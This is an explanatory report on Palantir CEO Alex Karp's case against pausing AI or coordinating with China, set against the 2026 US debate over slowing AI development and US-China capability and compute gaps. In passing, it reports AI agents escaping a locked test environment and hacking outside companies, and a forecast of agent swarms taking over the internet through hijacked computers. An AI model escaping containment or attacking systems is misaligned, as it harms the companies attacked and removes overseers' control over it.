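# Alex Karp's case against AI safety coordination with China, and his charge that US labs underrate geopolitical competition

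## Alex Karp, Palantir and the dispute over slowing AI

Alex Karp is a co-founder and the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. He says he would favour pausing AI completely if the United States had no adversaries, but that because it does, it must win. He also thinks the American companies building the most advanced AI take the rivalry too lightly.

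In 2026, both American politics and the AI industry were divided over whether the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety, which Karp argues against. AI could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some of the people who build it worry about losing control of the systems. AI safety coordination means any arrangement between states to reduce these dangers, however modest. China is the hard case because it is both America's main competitor in AI and its main strategic rival.

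### What Palantir sells, and to whom

Karp started Palantir in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel, whom he had met at Stanford Law School, and three others. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund with ties to the CIA, put in about $2 million and introduced the founders to intelligence analysts, whose demands shaped the software through two years of revisions. The resulting product, Gotham, lets an analyst search across databases that agencies used to keep apart. By 2013 at least a dozen parts of the US government were using Palantir's software, among them the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Marine Corps. Ukraine's armed forces use Gotham. Foundry, a later platform, serves mostly civilian customers, and Palantir's corporate clients have included Airbus and Morgan Stanley. A newer product, AIP, connects a customer's data to language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that other companies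 train.

Palantir supplies AI to soldiers and officials. It is not a frontier lab like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Karp therefore talks about those labs as an outsider, and he has a commercial interest of his own.

Governments supply about half of Palantir's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, businesses paid $1.168 billion of the company's $2.313 billion in revenue, according to a Chinese report on its results, 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Governments paid the remaining $1.145 billion or so. American customers, public and private together, accounted for 84 per cent of the total. The US government alone paid $953 million (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*), about 41 per cent of the company's revenue. All other governments combined paid less than $200 million.

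It was also the first quarter in which American businesses paid Palantir more than the American government did, as Dina (2026) reported in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*. Businesses paid $984 million and the government paid $953 million. Sales to the US government still grew 96 per cent in a year, the same rate as the company as a whole, so the government's share of revenue did not change. The foreign share fell from about a quarter to about a sixth, which left Palantir more dependent on the United States for revenue than it was a year earlier.

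Palantir's government contracts, Karp's politics and the company's visibility help to explain why he gets a hearing in Washington. The Navy gave Palantir a contract worth nearly $1 billion in November 2024, and by May 2025 the second Trump administration had added a Defense Department contract of $795 million. Karp was a major donor to Joe Biden and said in 2024 that he would vote against Donald Trump, but by November 2025 he was praising Trump's decisions on AI, and Palantir helped to pay for the ballroom Trump planned at the White House. Gerut puts the company's value at $430 billion and quotes Karp's boast that its results calls are "by far the most-watched earnings calls in the world".

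None of this proves that anyone in government takes policy from him. He has no technical training, and his degrees are in philosophy, law and social theory. But he can claim two decades of experience selling software to the agencies that would have to use it in a war.

### From talks to a joint pause

People who argue about "cooperating with China on AI" can mean very different things by it. The main possibilities, from easiest to hardest, look like this:

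| Level | What each government does | What it loses if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Sends officials to explain how it sees the risks | Time, and perhaps some information |
| Incident channel | Warns the other when an AI system gets loose or causes damage by accident | Little: it is back where it was without the channel |
| Shared testing standards | Tests its own models for the same dangers, in the same way | The cost and delay of tests that the other skipped |
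| Verified limits | Caps something measurable, such as the compute (chips and processing power) in one training run, and lets the other check | Some of its position, until the checks catch the breach |
| Joint pause | Stops developing more capable models for a time | Possibly its lead |

Each step down the table requires both governments to give up more and to know more about what the other is doing. An incident channel needs almost no trust. If a group of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a laboratory in one country and attacked networks in another, the second government would have to guess whether the attack was an accident or an act of war. A phone call would help both governments, even if they detest each other, because neither wants to fight over a mistake. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 even as they continued their arms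 race.

Shared testing standards require a bit more. Two governments could agree on how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and each could then run the test at home without showing the other its models. Some details would still be sensitive, since a good test of a dangerous skill reveals something about the skill. But a country that ran the tests while its rival faked them would lose only weeks or months, and it would learn something about its own models.

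The rivalry starts to matter when countries consider verified limits on AI development. A limit is worth little to a suspicious government unless it can check that the other side is complying. A joint pause needs the same checks, and the stakes are higher because a country that secretly continued development while the other stopped could gain a great deal.

A pause also differs from a slowdown, though politicians often blur the distinction. A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a time, while a slowdown lets it continue at a limited pace. Countries or companies can do either one jointly or alone.

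These distinctions matter for Karp's argument because an objection to one step may not apply to the next. "If we stop, they will overtake us" is an objection to stopping unilaterally. It applies to a joint pause only if the other side would cheat and get away with it for long enough to matter, and it doesn't apply to a hotline. Someone could still oppose talks because, for example, a rival might use them to stall, but that is a separate objection and needs its own evidence. Optimists need the same caution, since a working hotline would be very weak evidence that either government would let foreign inspectors near its data centres.

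### The letter, the call to slow down and the president's reply

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the American dispute to April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI. At the same time, it disclosed that its own AI now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without much human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

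An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, all of them employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies building frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. On 2 August the blogger Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324.

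The letter asked for less than its name might suggest. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They left open when those tools should be used. OpenAI's statement of support, which thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also gave no date, saying only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The blog post argued for acting early because companies, and eventually governments, would have to cooperate and could not improvise the means in a crisis.

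On 12 September Amodei decided that it was time to slow AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. His most alarming forecast concerned the kind of escape that OpenAI had just reported, and Berkowitz (2026) quoted it at length in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

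He proposed a slowdown, not a pause, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast". Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees to check its safety procedures and report incidents, and he asked the other labs to do the same. He argued that democratic countries should first agree on safety standards among themselves, then try the harder task of coordinating with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with principles for legislation.

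The leaders of three other labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed on the need for a slower pace, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. This took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back when they could not be sure that their competitors would, and noted that Anthropic itself had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone was worth it.

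President Trump first responded the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that the United States should stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The remark is a very clear example of race framing, the view that AI is a contest between states in which finishing first matters more than most other aims. He did allow that "we can put guardrails", but by 14 September his position had hardened. Chitwood's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (2026) reports him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", and CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he complained of a "sick conspiracy" against the technology.

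Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the race argument more fully. He opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, although Amodei had asked only for a slower pace. He also said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". That goes much further than objecting to a treaty, since it would also be a reason to oppose a hasty testing law that applied only in the United States.

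Other critics hardly mentioned China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. NPR carried his reply alongside Johnson's, and the two seem inconsistent, because if slowing down hands the race to China, it does so whether Congress orders it or the four biggest labs choose it. Sacks may only have been calling the labs' bluff. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suspected that the motive was market power, and accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

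Supporters of a slowdown also had concerns about the rivalry. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China" and, in the same message, called for compulsory testing of frontier models. In the essay, Amodei wrote that one reason to build AI at all was that holding back might leave it to authoritarian powers.

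Within days the debate had reached a political stalemate, with Congress divided and inactive. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Karp's conclusion is close to Trump's, but his reasoning is different. Trump dismissed the danger as exaggerated, whereas Karp says he would accept a complete pause in a world without adversaries, which suggests he takes the danger seriously. Proof that AI is dangerous would therefore weaken Trump's argument but not Karp's, which depends on what adversaries would do.

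## What Karp has said about China, adversaries and pausing AI

Karp has argued against a pause in a newspaper essay, a statement to the Senate, a co-written book and several years of interviews. He sometimes names the rival as China, sometimes as China, Russia and Iran, and often just as "our adversaries". Sometimes he opposes pausing advanced AI in general, and sometimes only AI for the armed forces.

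### The atomic bomb essay and the Senate statement

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Karp rejected the idea in a BBC radio interview that June. According to Times News' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Opposes Call on AI Pause* (2023), he said the people asking for a pause had no real products of their own. TVC News quoted him as saying that "allowing other people to win both on commercial areas and on the battlefield" while America studied the technology was "a really bad strategy". He thought a race was already under way, and that other countries, "especially our adversaries", could not let the United States keep its advantage.

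Karp made the argument much more fully in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), which The New York Times published in July. He compared the people building AI with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later said that physicists had "known sin". Karp conceded that fears about AI were "not unjustified", since even the scientists who built the models could not explain how they worked, and that connecting weapons to increasingly autonomous software would bring risks. He wanted technical barriers and regulations to limit AI programs' ability to connect themselves to electricity grids, military networks and air traffic control.

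He still called a halt "misguided". America's adversaries, he wrote, "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with military uses, and they would punish any hesitation. He never named China, and he mentioned Russia only to say that Palantir had never been in the country, though people had often asked when it decided to pull out.

The essay does not quite answer the open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training larger models. Karp's examples were engineers who refused to work for the military: Google employees who protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018 and Microsoft employees who protested against an Army contract in 2019. During the pause, a government could have kept putting existing models into weapons at any pace. To rule out the pause, Karp also needed to show that the next generation of models would determine who had the better weapons,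 and he offered little support for that.

Karp also wrote in 2023 that the ability to build the tools of force, combined with a credible threat to use them, is often the foundation of effective negotiation with an adversary. He quoted the game theorist Thomas Schelling: "The power to hurt is bargaining power." Karp did not dismiss negotiation, but he thought that strength had to come first. Schelling also argued, in a 1961 book with Morton Halperin, that enemies could both gain from agreeing to limit their arms.

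Karp acknowledged that Palantir had "a stake in this debate", and his critics pointed to it. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, warned readers to watch for self-interest when anyone calls for closer links between the technology industry and the armed forces. Meyer noted that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had also said that a pause would only benefit China, and had also invested in military AI. Meyer conceded that China's military AI might be advancing fast enough to justify the alarm, but wrote that "the knockout evidence isn't public".

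In November 2023 Karp attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as did Chinese officials. His attendance is weak evidence of his views, since people with very different opinions on pausing AI went too.

A month later he gave the Senate a written statement for one of Senator Chuck Schumer's advisory forums on AI. "We cannot pause our efforts", Karp (2023) wrote in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*. He thought a pause was impossible, and also unwise because America's adversaries had no such reservations about the technology. This time he named China and Russia, which he said were rapidly bringing AI into their military operations. He wanted human oversight of military AI and "reasonable standards and regulations". He also wanted Congress to raise AI's share of the defence budget from about 0.2 per cent ($1.8 billion) to 1 per cent ($8.42 billion), and to require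 the Pentagon to buy AI software from commercial suppliers, which include Palantir, where they had a suitable product.

Karp also warned in the statement that if the United States and its allies did not lead in governing AI as well as developing it, their adversaries would, and that those adversaries wanted to "set the global norms for its use". He was describing international rules as something one side writes and the other has to live with. He also wrote that America should seize its advantage in military AI "independent of the behavior of America's adversaries", because the technology would improve its forces in any case. If he meant that literally, restraint by China would not have changed his advice.

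### From "our adversaries" to China

In a New York Times interview in August 2024, Karp said the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran on three fronts (Fortune, 2024). He wanted the Pentagon to keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed. He argued that nuclear deterrence had become less effective because the West was very unlikely to use anything like a nuclear bomb, "whereas our adversaries might". He made a similar point about AI when he told the Senate that adversaries did not share American reservations, and in both cases he expected them to exploit the other side's restraint.

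*The Technological Republic*, which Karp wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, and published in early 2025, is mainly an attack on Silicon Valley. It argues that talented engineers have spent decades on apps and social media while neglecting the defence work that their country's "enduring yet fragile" advantage over its adversaries depends on.

In January 2025, Karp told CNBC that the United States needed to "run harder, run faster" to develop more advanced AI. Newsio's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* (2025) quotes him on the channel again on 5 June, saying "My general bias on AI is it is dangerous." He said there were positive and negative consequences, and that "either we win or China will win". He thought the United States was ahead at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*. Neither outlet reported any mention of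 a pause.

In November 2025 Karp told Axios that either the United States or China would be "the dominant player", with "very different rules depending on who wins". Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* also quotes him as saying that "the chance of world survival goes up" as America becomes stronger and more dominant. This is a stronger claim than the usual argument for racing, which a person could accept while thinking that racing makes the world more dangerous, as long as they preferred it to losing.

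The interviewer invited Karp to "go dark" about what AI might do, but Gizmodo thought he "didn't really get to the downside". Karp allowed that AI could go wrong in lots of ways, but said the United States had to "absorb a lot of risk" (Axios, *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race*, 2025).

### A pause, if there were no adversaries

Karp's best-known remark on pausing AI began to circulate in March 2026. He said that "if we didn't have adversaries" he would be "very in favor of pausing this technology completely, but we do". He names no country in that sentence, and its origin is hard to trace. gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), a machine-written article dated 13 March, took the quote from an X post by the AI commentator Rohan Paul and did not identify an interview as its source. A note at the end of the article dates Paul's post to May 2025, ten months earlier.

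The line about pausing most likely comes from Karp's CNBC interview on 12 March 2026. Another machine-written page, gentic.news' *Alex Karp*, lists a warning from him that day that pausing would surrender the lead to China. In Particle News' summary of what appears to be the same interview, Karp made the same argument in different words, calling AI dangerous to society and giving national security as the only reason to press on with it. But Gizmodo's long account of the interview, *Palantir CEO Insists He Doesn’t Support Regime Change Wars*, does not include the line about pausing, so CNBC is only a probable source.

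Both gentic.news pages also link Karp to the economic argument that investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure is propping up American growth, though the words may be Paul's. If they are Karp's, they give him a reason to reject a pause even in a world without adversaries, which would be hard to reconcile with the remark.

Karp's willingness to pause AI in a friendlier world is weak evidence that he shares the fears of the people now asking for a slowdown. When he discussed AI's dangers on CNBC, he talked mostly about politics. He said that AI would reduce the economic power of highly educated voters, many of them women and Democrats, and increase that of working-class men with vocational training, and that this would disrupt every part of society. Amodei, by contrast, fears that people will lose control of the systems, a danger Karp touched on in 2023 when he asked for barriers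 around power grids and military networks.

Karp was more precise with Fortune on the same day, when he discussed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the company could write limits on military use into its contracts (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*). He said he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints if "we knew China and Russia and Iran wouldn't build" AI products for use against people trying to kill American soldiers. But he said those countries would build them and use them against the United States. He called this a fact, not an opinion, and concluded that the military should have "wide license" to use AI.

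The two remarks set different conditions for restraint. No treaty could produce a world without adversaries, but inspectors can sometimes establish that a government is not building a particular weapon. Taken literally, the Fortune remark therefore leaves room for an agreement if each side could check that the other is complying, though this would be much harder for software than for missiles. The remark also contradicts Karp's Senate statement that the case for military AI held whatever the adversaries did. He does not consider an agreement, because he treats the adversaries' plans as settled. He may be right about what they will do if no one is bound by limits, but he did not address whether they would do the same under an agreement that also bound the United States.

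Other remarks from about this time are less useful than they look. According to translated extracts that Krasnova selected, Karp described both war and business as winner-take-all in a CNBC interview about the Iran war, but he was talking about military power and investment in general. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026) is a podcast of his talk at a summit held by the venture capital firm a16z. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned at the same summit that companies that refused to help the military were inviting nationalisation. The phrase "zero-sum" comes from the firm's title for the podcast, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Karp's.

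### After March 2026

In April Palantir posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic* on X, where it had 32 million views within days. According to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the summary argues that the atomic age is ending, that a new era of deterrence will rest on AI, and that American companies must therefore build AI weapons, because adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build them. Karp had used the same words in the New York Times almost three years earlier. Palantir repeated them unchanged, although AI had advanced in that time from stacking eggs on a book, his example of what GPT-4 could do, to finding long-hidden security flaws.

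During a later debate in Washington about regulation, Karp urged the government not to follow Europe's example or ban open models, which anyone can download and run. Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*, which described China as a major competitor, reported that he said it was important to keep winning in mind. He was applying the race argument to domestic rules, as Mike Johnson would in September.

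At the start of September, at an event in North Carolina with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Karp said that he did not think the AI revolution was "100 per cent good", but that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now". IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) also reports that he rejected "the doom message", though he granted that it had "elements of truth", and blamed an unnamed company for frightening people with it every day. He mentioned China only as one of several Asian countries where AI might meet less political resistance than in the United States.

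"AI is dangerous" and "either we win or China will win" do not together imply that America should race, because racing could be more dangerous than losing. Karp's remark about being left behind adds the missing comparison between those dangers, though he qualified it with "probably" and gave no estimate of either. He was also talking mainly about countries that are slow to adopt AI, and a country can adopt AI quickly without training the most advanced models itself.

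On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a clip of Karp appeared in China with a caption that translates the March remark almost word for word. The caption, in Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026), adds that people who advocate a pause are out of touch with reality and are in effect saying that the adversary should win. It gives no date or occasion for the remark. The clip is probably an old one, reposted because of Amodei's essay. Karp may have repeated the remark, but four days later a CNBC presenter asked him where he stood on the safety warnings, which would have been an odd question if he had just answered Amodei in public.

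When he answered that question on 17 September, Karp talked mostly about intellectual property, although the heads of four leading labs had said that week that AI should slow down. He said there were "really different kinds of safety issues", and that the one that made his clients "livid" was the fear that their data and business methods would end up in AI models that their competitors could use. The sub-heading of Tech Times UK's *How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a Condom?* (2026) describes him as blasting "sweeping safety demands", but nothing the article quotes supports this. In those quotations Karp, the best-known opponent of a pause, neither backs nor opposes Amodei's slowdown, and he does not mention China.

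Karp gave another long interview, to POLITICO's Playbook newsletter, on 11 November. The account of it in Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026) covers party politics and does not mention China or AI safety. Karp called himself a lifelong Democrat, described Palantir's products as "essentially progressive" and said that the Democrats had changed enough to win back his support in 2028.

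### China and the pause seldom appear together

| Statement | Is it about a pause? | Whom does he name? |
|---|---|---|
| BBC, June 2023 | Yes | "Our adversaries" |
| New York Times essay, July 2023 | Yes | "Our adversaries" |
| Senate statement, December 2023 | Yes | China and Russia |
| CNBC, June 2025 | No | China |
| Axios, November 2025 | No | China |
| The remark on pausing "completely", March 2026 | Yes | "Adversaries" |
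| Fortune, March 2026 | No: legal limits on military AI | China, Russia and Iran |
| 22-point summary, April 2026 | Only a pause on AI weapons | "Adversaries" |
| Event with Lutnick, September 2026 | No | China, as a country that may adopt AI easily |

Karp tends to name China when he talks about who will win, and to say "adversaries" when he talks about pausing. The Senate statement is the clearest exception. The common summary of his position, that a pause would hand victory to China, mostly combines these two sets of remarks. That reading is fair, because he clearly counts China among the adversaries. But he also counts Russia and Iran, and neither is a serious competitor in building frontier models. If he means that a pause must include every hostile state, an agreement with China alone would not satisfy him.

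Karp does not discuss an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety in any of these statements. He does not say whether he would support a hotline for AI accidents, shared testing standards or limits that each country could verify. The claim that he opposes coordination rests on his opposition to pausing, which is reasonable evidence that he would oppose a joint pause but weak evidence that he would oppose a hotline. He comes closest to the subject in the two documents from 2023, where he treats strength as the basis for negotiation and influence over global norms as a benefit of leading. Someone who held both views might still sign an agreement if America could dictate most of the terms.

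He has stated his conclusion, that the United States must not pause, many times. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. AI is dangerous, but being left behind is more dangerous. *Stated.* He said the first part on CNBC in June 2025 and the second, with some hesitation, in September 2026.
2. One side will win. *Stated*, in June and November 2025, with China as the only other contender. He did not say what would count as winning, except that the winner's rules would be very different from the loser's.
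3. A pause lets the adversary win. *Stated* in 2023, about a pause that adversaries would ignore. That a joint pause would end the same way is *inferred*.
4. The adversary will not hold back. *Stated* in 2023 and again in March 2026, when he called it a fact. That the adversary would also cheat on an agreement with inspections is *inferred*.
5. Labs that ignore all this are unrealistic. *Partly inferred.* The Chinese caption has him saying it about people who advocate a pause. To extend it to the labs, one has to add his separate complaints, such as the charge on CNBC in July 2026, which SiliconANGLE reported, that they would supply America's adversaries but not its military.

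## The claim that either the United States or China will win

Karp has never defined winning, and his remarks fit three different contests. On CNBC in January 2025, he talked about building the most capable AI. In the 2023 essay and the Senate statement, he discussed AI in the armed forces. In September 2026, he talked mostly about adopting AI across the economy.

The United States could win one of these races and lose another. A lead also lasts much longer in some races than in others, which matters for the argument about pausing. A short pause does a country little harm if it can make up the lost ground in a year, but could be disastrous if whoever finishes first stays ahead permanently.

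### The most capable model

Winning the AI race can mean having the best model at a given moment, as the United States does now, or building AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" depends on the second, stronger meaning, because the country with the best model today may not have it next year.

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days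 earlier. By 3 December, Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 had a score of 368.

The 93-day figure depends on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since because the model hasn't changed. It will shrink again when a better open-weight model comes out. The figure is also not a forecast of how long Moonshot will need to match Fable 5.2. Since 2024 the gap at release has risen and fallen without a steady trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026.

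The gap in hacking ability is wider, at six to seven months. Barry published this estimate in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one index. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the estimate is based on GLM-5.3 scoring between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

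Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been four months behind on average in general ability since January, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the gap in hacking was narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

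A few months can make a big difference when models improve this fast. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. But the British institute and its American counterpart also tested it on hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete, working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

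A country in second place can still do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the point of winning is to be safe from an adversary's AI, a half-year lead doesn't achieve that.

All of these figures use open-weight models as an imperfect stand-in for China. Some open-weight models are American. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one. Chinese companies can also keep their strongest models closed, in which case China is more advanced than the open-weight figures show. American labs have unreleased models too, which makes the true gap larger. The stand-in was probably good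 in July. Chris McGuire, a China and technology specialist, thought Kimi K3 was likely both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model anywhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

People who compare the two countries disagree about how to describe the gap in AI. In November, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and technology, called the American lead "undisputed" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and put it at six to nine months. In April, Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reported on a Stanford study that found China had almost caught up in chatbot performance. The gap may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months and blamed American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which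 means training a model on a better model's answers.

For two and a half years, American companies have stayed ahead, with the best open-weight models two to six months behind them. That is poor evidence that anyone is about to win the race, but it doesn't rule that out. Winning in the strong sense depends on AI taking over most of the work of improving AI, which hasn't happened yet but could make a lead of a few months start to grow. Anthropic's disclosure in June that its AI wrote most of its code is a reason to take this possibility seriously. How much a lead grew would then depend largely on who had more computing power.

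### Compute

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Wang also estimates a ratio of roughly seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates nine to one.

The remaining 18 per cent or so went to other countries, which together received more than China did. People who talk about a two-sided race hardly mention these countries.

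Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much electrical power the buildings could handle, then combined that with Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips were running inside. Their estimate was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

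China can't quickly close the gap with its own chips. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each is less powerful, so Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because export controls keep it from getting the equipment it needs.

Worldwide, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes a little over two years. This is a rough estimate of how far behind China is in compute, and it is much longer than a three-month gap between models.

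China does have one big advantage, which is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think its enormous power plant building programme could help it narrow the gap. Power is of limited use without chips, but it would matter a lot if the export controls failed or Huawei improved faster than expected. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, warn that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead".

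Parrack makes the most careful estimate of how much the compute helps. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, and more AI researchers if AI can do the research. But doubling the experiments doesn't double the speed of progress, because many have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Even if the models stayed equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China, to do office work or defend against cyberattacks.

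Parrack also thinks the American lead in models is "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal them. A spy who copied a model's weights could erase a months-long lead overnight, and faster research would only give the spy a better model to copy. Chips are much harder to steal. Parrack concludes that the United States can slow its research as long as it keeps its advantage in compute and uses the time to secure its labs.

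Karp's case is weaker if the lead in models is short and easy to steal. The United States may then have little to lose by slowing down, and better security might protect it more than speed would. The strong version of winning could still support his argument, but he would have to defend a forecast about self-improving AI, and his public statements are mostly about other things.

### Military use

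A country would win the military race if AI made its forces so much better that an adversary would expect to lose a war, or wouldn't dare start one. Having the best model wouldn't be enough, because an army also needs data, drones, secure networks and soldiers who trust the software, and it needs them in time to use them. An army with a year-old model in every headquarters could easily beat one that hadn't yet signed the contract for a better model.

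The benchmarks in the previous sections therefore measure only part of what matters in a war. Cyberattack tests are the most relevant, because hacking is itself a military activity. There is much less public evidence about how well China's armed forces use AI, and Meyer's 2023 complaint that the knockout evidence wasn't public still applies. Given Palantir's customers, Karp may know more than he can say, but readers can't check it.

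A military lead in software may also not last long. In Ukraine, both armies have repeatedly copied each other's drones and found ways to jam them within months. A country can stay ahead in such a contest only by continuing to improve, which fits Karp's advice to keep building but not his claim that one country will win.

Karp also expects AI to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, according to the 22-point summary that Palantir posted in April 2026. But nuclear deterrence didn't have one winner. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and for the next four decades each deterred the other. If AI weapons work the same way, the United States needs enough of them to deter an attack, but it doesn't need to be the only country that has them, or even to have the best.

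Karp told Axios he wanted America to be dominant, which is a much more ambitious goal than deterrence. He may think deterrence between two equal powers is too dangerous with AI, or that the West would be too squeamish to make its threats believable, as he suggested in 2024 about nuclear weapons. These would be reasons to want dominance, but they don't show that America can achieve it.

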